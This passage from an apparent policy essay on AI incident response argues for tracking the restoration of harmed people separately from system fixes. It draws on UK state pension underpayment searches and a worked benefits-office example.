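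For such conditions they suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would monitor the rate of harm and escalate when it changed abnormally. That seems right for the population as a whole, but it shouldn't be a reason to treat an identified person's injury as part of the normal rate. Adam Raine's death, for example, can still be an incident with its own record.

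### When nobody can find the victims

British pensions offer some evidence of how many of the people harmed a large search can find, though the errors were made by officials, not AI. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reported an estimate that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid 134,000 pensioners, of whom 94,000 were still alive. The department's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) reported that about 877,000 checks between January 2021 and March 2025 identified 130,948 underpayments, with £804.7 million owed. Some pension claims appear more than once in the totals for checks and underpayments.

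Tracing more than 100,000 people is possible, but it took four years and depended on good records. The estates of people who had died were the hardest to trace, and the National Audit Office found that in August 2021 the department had no approved plan for tracing them. Which?'s *Bereaved families may miss out on underpaid state pension refunds* (2021) reported that around 15,000 refunds would never be paid and that the true number might never be known. The department declared the exercise complete in 2025, even though it still hadn't found an estate to pay in some cases.

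Another pension search, for people (mostly mothers) whose records lacked credits for time at home with children, went much worse. The department had estimated that around 194,000 people could be due a correction, but Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach ‘vast majority’ of mothers* gives only 12,379 cases with arrears, about 6% of that number. Presumably these people were hard to find because the department couldn't search for something its records didn't contain. An AI operator that keeps no link between its system's outputs and the people they affected would have the same difficulty.

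A restoration rule can require a thorough search for the people harmed without keeping the incident open forever if the search fails, which would be unfair. Similarly, the duty quoted in *Can Data Work be Reparative?* is to attempt repair.

Searching for victims can also invade their privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting less personal data protects users but leaves investigators with less detailed logs, and that outsiders can sometimes identify people even from data stripped of names. Rite Aid, for example, might have had to run shoppers' faces through a similar system again to find the people its facial recognition had wrongly flagged.

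In many cases the operator can search for the people harmed without collecting new data. The benefits office already has its claimants' names and addresses, and the model's supplier could send it a list of affected case numbers without learning who the people are. The office should preserve the relevant logs as soon as it discovers the fault, restrict who can see them, and delete them once the search is over. Where tracing people would require new surveillance, a public notice is better, even though fewer people will come forward.

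### Fear of liability

A company that worries payment will look like an admission of fault can pay without admitting liability, as companies often do in settlements, and a rule can base the payment on harm instead of blame. The evidence from American hospitals also suggests that honesty about errors needn't raise an organisation's costs. Still, a payment that comes with a denial may not restore someone who mainly wanted the truth. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* quotes the view that wrongdoers should also acknowledge "the reality and the nature of the wrongs done".

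Engineers may become less candid too. Ezell and colleagues warn that organisations are unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing information about an incident, which can discourage full reporting. They recommend confidential reporting channels. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, where such channels exist, but adds that holding anyone accountable will probably require government intervention.

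A company could keep its detailed analysis of the causes confidential and publish how many people it had found, told and repaid. Separate statuses for fixing the system and restoring the people harmed make this easier, because the engineers' report and the victims' claims can be kept in different files. The separation can't be complete, because courts would still need the power to order disclosure of the analysis.

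The more serious danger is that companies will avoid declaring incidents at all. If declaring an incident commits a company to years of tracing and paying the people harmed, the company can save a lot of money by calling the event a near miss or undercounting those affected. Organizations already play down harm, even without a rule requiring restoration. Pi and colleagues report that Cruise, a self-driving car company, at first gave Californian regulators an account that left out its car dragging a pedestrian. An executive at NEDA, an American charity for people with eating disorders, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after evidence confirmed it.

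One answer is to let other people open the record, including those harmed, the organisations that use the system and the regulator, and to penalise concealment. This should work fairly well for banks or benefits offices, which regulators and auditors can inspect. It would do little in a voluntary scheme, where a company can stop taking part. An open channel would also attract false reports, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that AI agents are getting better at writing convincing ones. Someone would therefore have to check claims before the operator owed anything.

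### Provider or deployer?

When one company builds a model and another uses it, each can leave it to the other to help the people harmed. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which harmed people may go from one support desk to the next without getting help. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination lawsuit that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. Pi and colleagues report that the court rejected this argument, but the case was still unresolved when they wrote. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adapt the model to their own practice.

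A restoration rule should name who has the duty to restore people, rather than leave it with "the responsible party". The deployer is usually better placed to find, tell and pay the people harmed, because it knows who they are. The provider should have to supply the affected dates, versions and case numbers, and a contract can settle who bears the cost. But small deployers may get a poor deal, since Hopkins and colleagues note that model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility. A regulator could set a minimum share of the cost for the provider, so that a clinic or a small council doesn't pay for a fault it couldn't prevent.

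Separate statuses also suit the way companies supply AI. If 50 benefits offices use the same model, the provider has one fault to fix, but each office has its own list of people to repay. If the incident had to stay open until everyone was repaid, one slow office would keep it open for the provider and the other 49 offices.

### What a restoration criterion has to specify

"Restore the people affected" is too vague to use as a test for closing an incident. The benefits office would need written answers to seven questions, preferably before it counts anyone as restored.

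The choice of denominator matters most. If the office has repaid 2,700 people, it could report that as 67.5% of everyone affected, 75% of those it identified or 87% of those it contacted. It should report the share of everyone affected, because that is the only one of the three rates that doesn't improve when the office searches less.

Often nobody knows how many people were harmed, so the operator has to estimate the number. Suppose the model had stopped 100,000 claims, most of them correctly, and the office had no record of which were wrong. If it reviewed a random sample of 1,000 and found 40 wrong, the best estimate would be 4,000 people, with a 95% range of about 2,800 to 5,200. The 2,700 people repaid could be anywhere from 52% to 96% of the total. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the margin to fewer than 400 people either way. The office should publish the range with the rate and revise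 both as it learns more.

The criterion should also list the steps of the search. For the benefits office, these might be letters, phone calls and emails, a check of other departments' address records, and a public notice for the 400 people it can't name. Otherwise, a single letter to an old address could count as a search.

The office owes everyone in the example restarted payments, the missing money with interest, a corrected record and an explanation they can show to a landlord or a bank. The 150 people with further losses also need individual assessments. The office should avoid asking people to confirm details it already has. It was paying all 3,600 identified people before the incident, so it could restart payments to the same accounts without waiting for a reply. That would leave only the 400 unidentified people without money.

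Somebody other than the office should certify the result. An auditor could check a random sample of the repayments, and if 300 of them contained no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below about 1%. The auditor should also ask some of the people whether the money arrived, because a published total may not show whether money has been repaid or is still owed. *State Pension underpayments* gives £804.7 million as the amount owed in its text but as the amount repaid in its table, although some of the cases involve estates that the department has not found.

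Disputes should go to someone independent, with a deadline, and shouldn't hold up people who agree with their repayment. If the office and 90 of the 150 people can't agree on what an eviction cost, the office can record 90 disputes and close everyone else's case. Accepting the basic repayment shouldn't end a person's right to claim for further losses.

How much effort is reasonable depends on how much each person stands to gain. Suppose the office has identified 500 people it hasn't reached, and another round of tracing would cost £20 a person and find one in 20 of them. The office would spend £400 for each person found. That is poor value if it owes each of them £129 for nine missed days, but good value if it owes £5,200 for a missed year. The calculation shouldn't be the only test, since £129 can matter a great deal to someone on benefits. The office also shouldn't keep the money it fails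 to pay out, because it would then profit from a bad search. When it stops searching, it should label the incident "reasonable effort made, 1,300 people unpaid" to distinguish it from one in which everyone has been repaid.

Finally, the criterion should state what reopens the case. The office should reopen at least the affected person's claim when it finds a new victim, a new kind of loss or a mistake in the calculation. If the mistake affects many people, the office should reopen all their claims without waiting for each of them to complain. The pensions department completed its checks for two groups in December 2023, but its figures for them kept changing because people had up to two years to send further information. If the fault returns, the system status should reopen too, and anyone newly harmed should be added to the count of people harmed.

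### Near misses

If staff had noticed the 4,000 wrong decisions the night before they took effect, nobody would have lost any money. The people status should then read "not applicable", and the incident can close once the system is fixed. The operator should first have to check that nobody was harmed. A blank field could mean that nobody checked, and a company that wants to avoid paying has a reason to leave it blank. If staff had stopped all but 12 of the decisions, the event would be an incident with 12 people to repay, regardless of how many others could have been harmed.

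A near miss can still leave work to do outside the company. Gomez and colleagues ask whether a narrowly averted incident has revealed a type of failure that could affect other systems or countries. One of their test cases was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic, but it could have scored 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. In the benefits example, the equivalent task is to warn the other 49 offices before their payments stop. If a victim of a supposed near miss later comes forward, the "not applicable" should change to "open".
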